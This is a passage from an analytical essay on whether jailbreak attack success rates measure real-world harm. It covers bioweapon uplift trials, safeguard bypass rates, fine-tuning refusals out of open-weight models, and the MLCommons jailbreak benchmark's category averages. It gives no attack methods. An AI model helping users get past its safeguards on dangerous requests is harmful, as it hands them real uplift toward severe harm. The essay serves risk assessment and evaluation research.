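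The relation shows why that matters. If a future model had a risk ratio of 5 on the same laboratory tasks, it would add 26.4 completions per 100 people without safeguards. A 90% bypass rate would leave 23.8 of them and a 10% rate would leave 2.6. Better safeguards would then prevent about 21 completions, whereas at the trial's estimate of 1.32 the same improvement prevents 1.7. (The ratio of 5 is hypothetical, and no bench trial has found one that large.)

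Attacks may also not stay as rare as they have been. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted by Transformer that powerful AI would make "malicious (but otherwise average) people" more capable. If attacks are rare because few people have both the skill and the motive, a model that supplied the skill would remove part of the reason they are rare.

The expert testimony in the New York Times investigation is weaker evidence than it may seem. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said of one chatbot, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". That is worrying because not knowing what to ask is one obstacle for novices. But he had no comparison group, and his expertise helped him see which answers mattered. According to SFist's summary, experts still think an attack would take significant expertise.

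Sceptics have a good answer to the argument about future models. A bypass rate measured today applies to today's safeguards, which the developer of a closed model can strengthen in response to new evidence, as Anthropic did when it released Opus 4. Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks, and some scientists told the Times that tighter limits on biological questions could slow medical research. And if every null result can be set aside because a better model is coming, no trial could ever count against the precautionary view, so its supporters need to say what result would change their minds.

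The best argument for precaution is Righetti's point that safeguards can take months to build and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The attack that Zhu and colleagues tested also shows that adding classifiers does not guarantee a low bypass rate.

The two sides disagree more about what to do before the next trials than about the existing ones. The sceptical reading better fits the evidence on novices doing laboratory work with mid-2025 models, although the trial could not rule out that the models doubled a small success rate. The precautionary argument is stronger for a release that nobody can reverse. For a closed model, much depends on whether the developer can strengthen its safeguards as quickly as the sceptics assume.

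### When a high rate matters

A high attack success rate is weak evidence of danger when the model's answers add little to a web search, when people can't act on them, or when the jailbreak has made the answers wrong. RAND's more compliant model illustrates the first case, because it answered its users but did not improve their plans.

A high attack success rate is much stronger evidence of risk when a trial without safeguards has found a large gain. With Opus 4, that gain was 38 points on a written plan. If 90% of users could get past the safeguards without losing accuracy, the average gain across all users would be about 34 points, compared with about 4 points if 10% could. In such a case, most of the available help depends on whether the safeguards hold, although a better plan does not necessarily lead to a successful attack.

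The attack success rate also matters a great deal when the model's output is itself the harm, as with fake sexual images of real people. Image models let non-experts make such images without a laboratory or further skill, and people have already used open models to do so. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of these images considerable. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold, since models have become much better at hacking.

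The measured attack success rate, whether high or low, matters less for open-weight models because users can train the refusals out. The chance of getting past the refusals is then close to 1, and the danger depends on how much the model helps and how many people try to misuse it.

### Why an average over mixed requests cannot settle it

Most jailbreak tests combine many kinds of harm in a single figure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on eleven kinds of hazard, from indiscriminate weapons to defamation and intellectual property. Jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

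For indiscriminate weapons, the share of unsafe answers started at only 3.65% and rose by 14.20 points under attack, to almost five times its original level. The safeguards in that category looked better than average before the attacks but deteriorated nearly twice as much as average under them, and the overall figures show neither fact. The overall average also combines very different models: the three smallest got worse by about 21 points on average, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before.

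The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each hazard. A model that answers only the 24 weapons requests has an unsafe rate of 24 ÷ 264, or 9.1%, and so does a model that answers only the 24 defamation requests. People need little help to write a defamatory sentence, so the uplift from the defamation answers is probably close to zero. The uplift from the weapons answers could be negligible or very large, and we can't tell which from the score.

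Estimating the added successes across several kinds of harm requires multiplying the number of people who try, the bypass rate and the uplift for each kind, then adding the results with more weight on the more severe harms. An average bypass rate can replace the separate rates only if the other two terms and the severity are about the same for every kind.

Harmful requests are not equally dangerous, and developers do not protect every category equally. Narrow classifiers like those Anthropic added for Opus 4 could block nearly all of the most dangerous requests, or almost none of them, and barely change an attack success rate averaged across many categories.

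Maple and colleagues also report separate rates for each hazard, which is a clear improvement. But a weapons category can still mix requests for textbook facts with requests for help on problems that trained people get stuck on. A success on either kind of request counts the same, although only help with the harder problems is likely to give much uplift.
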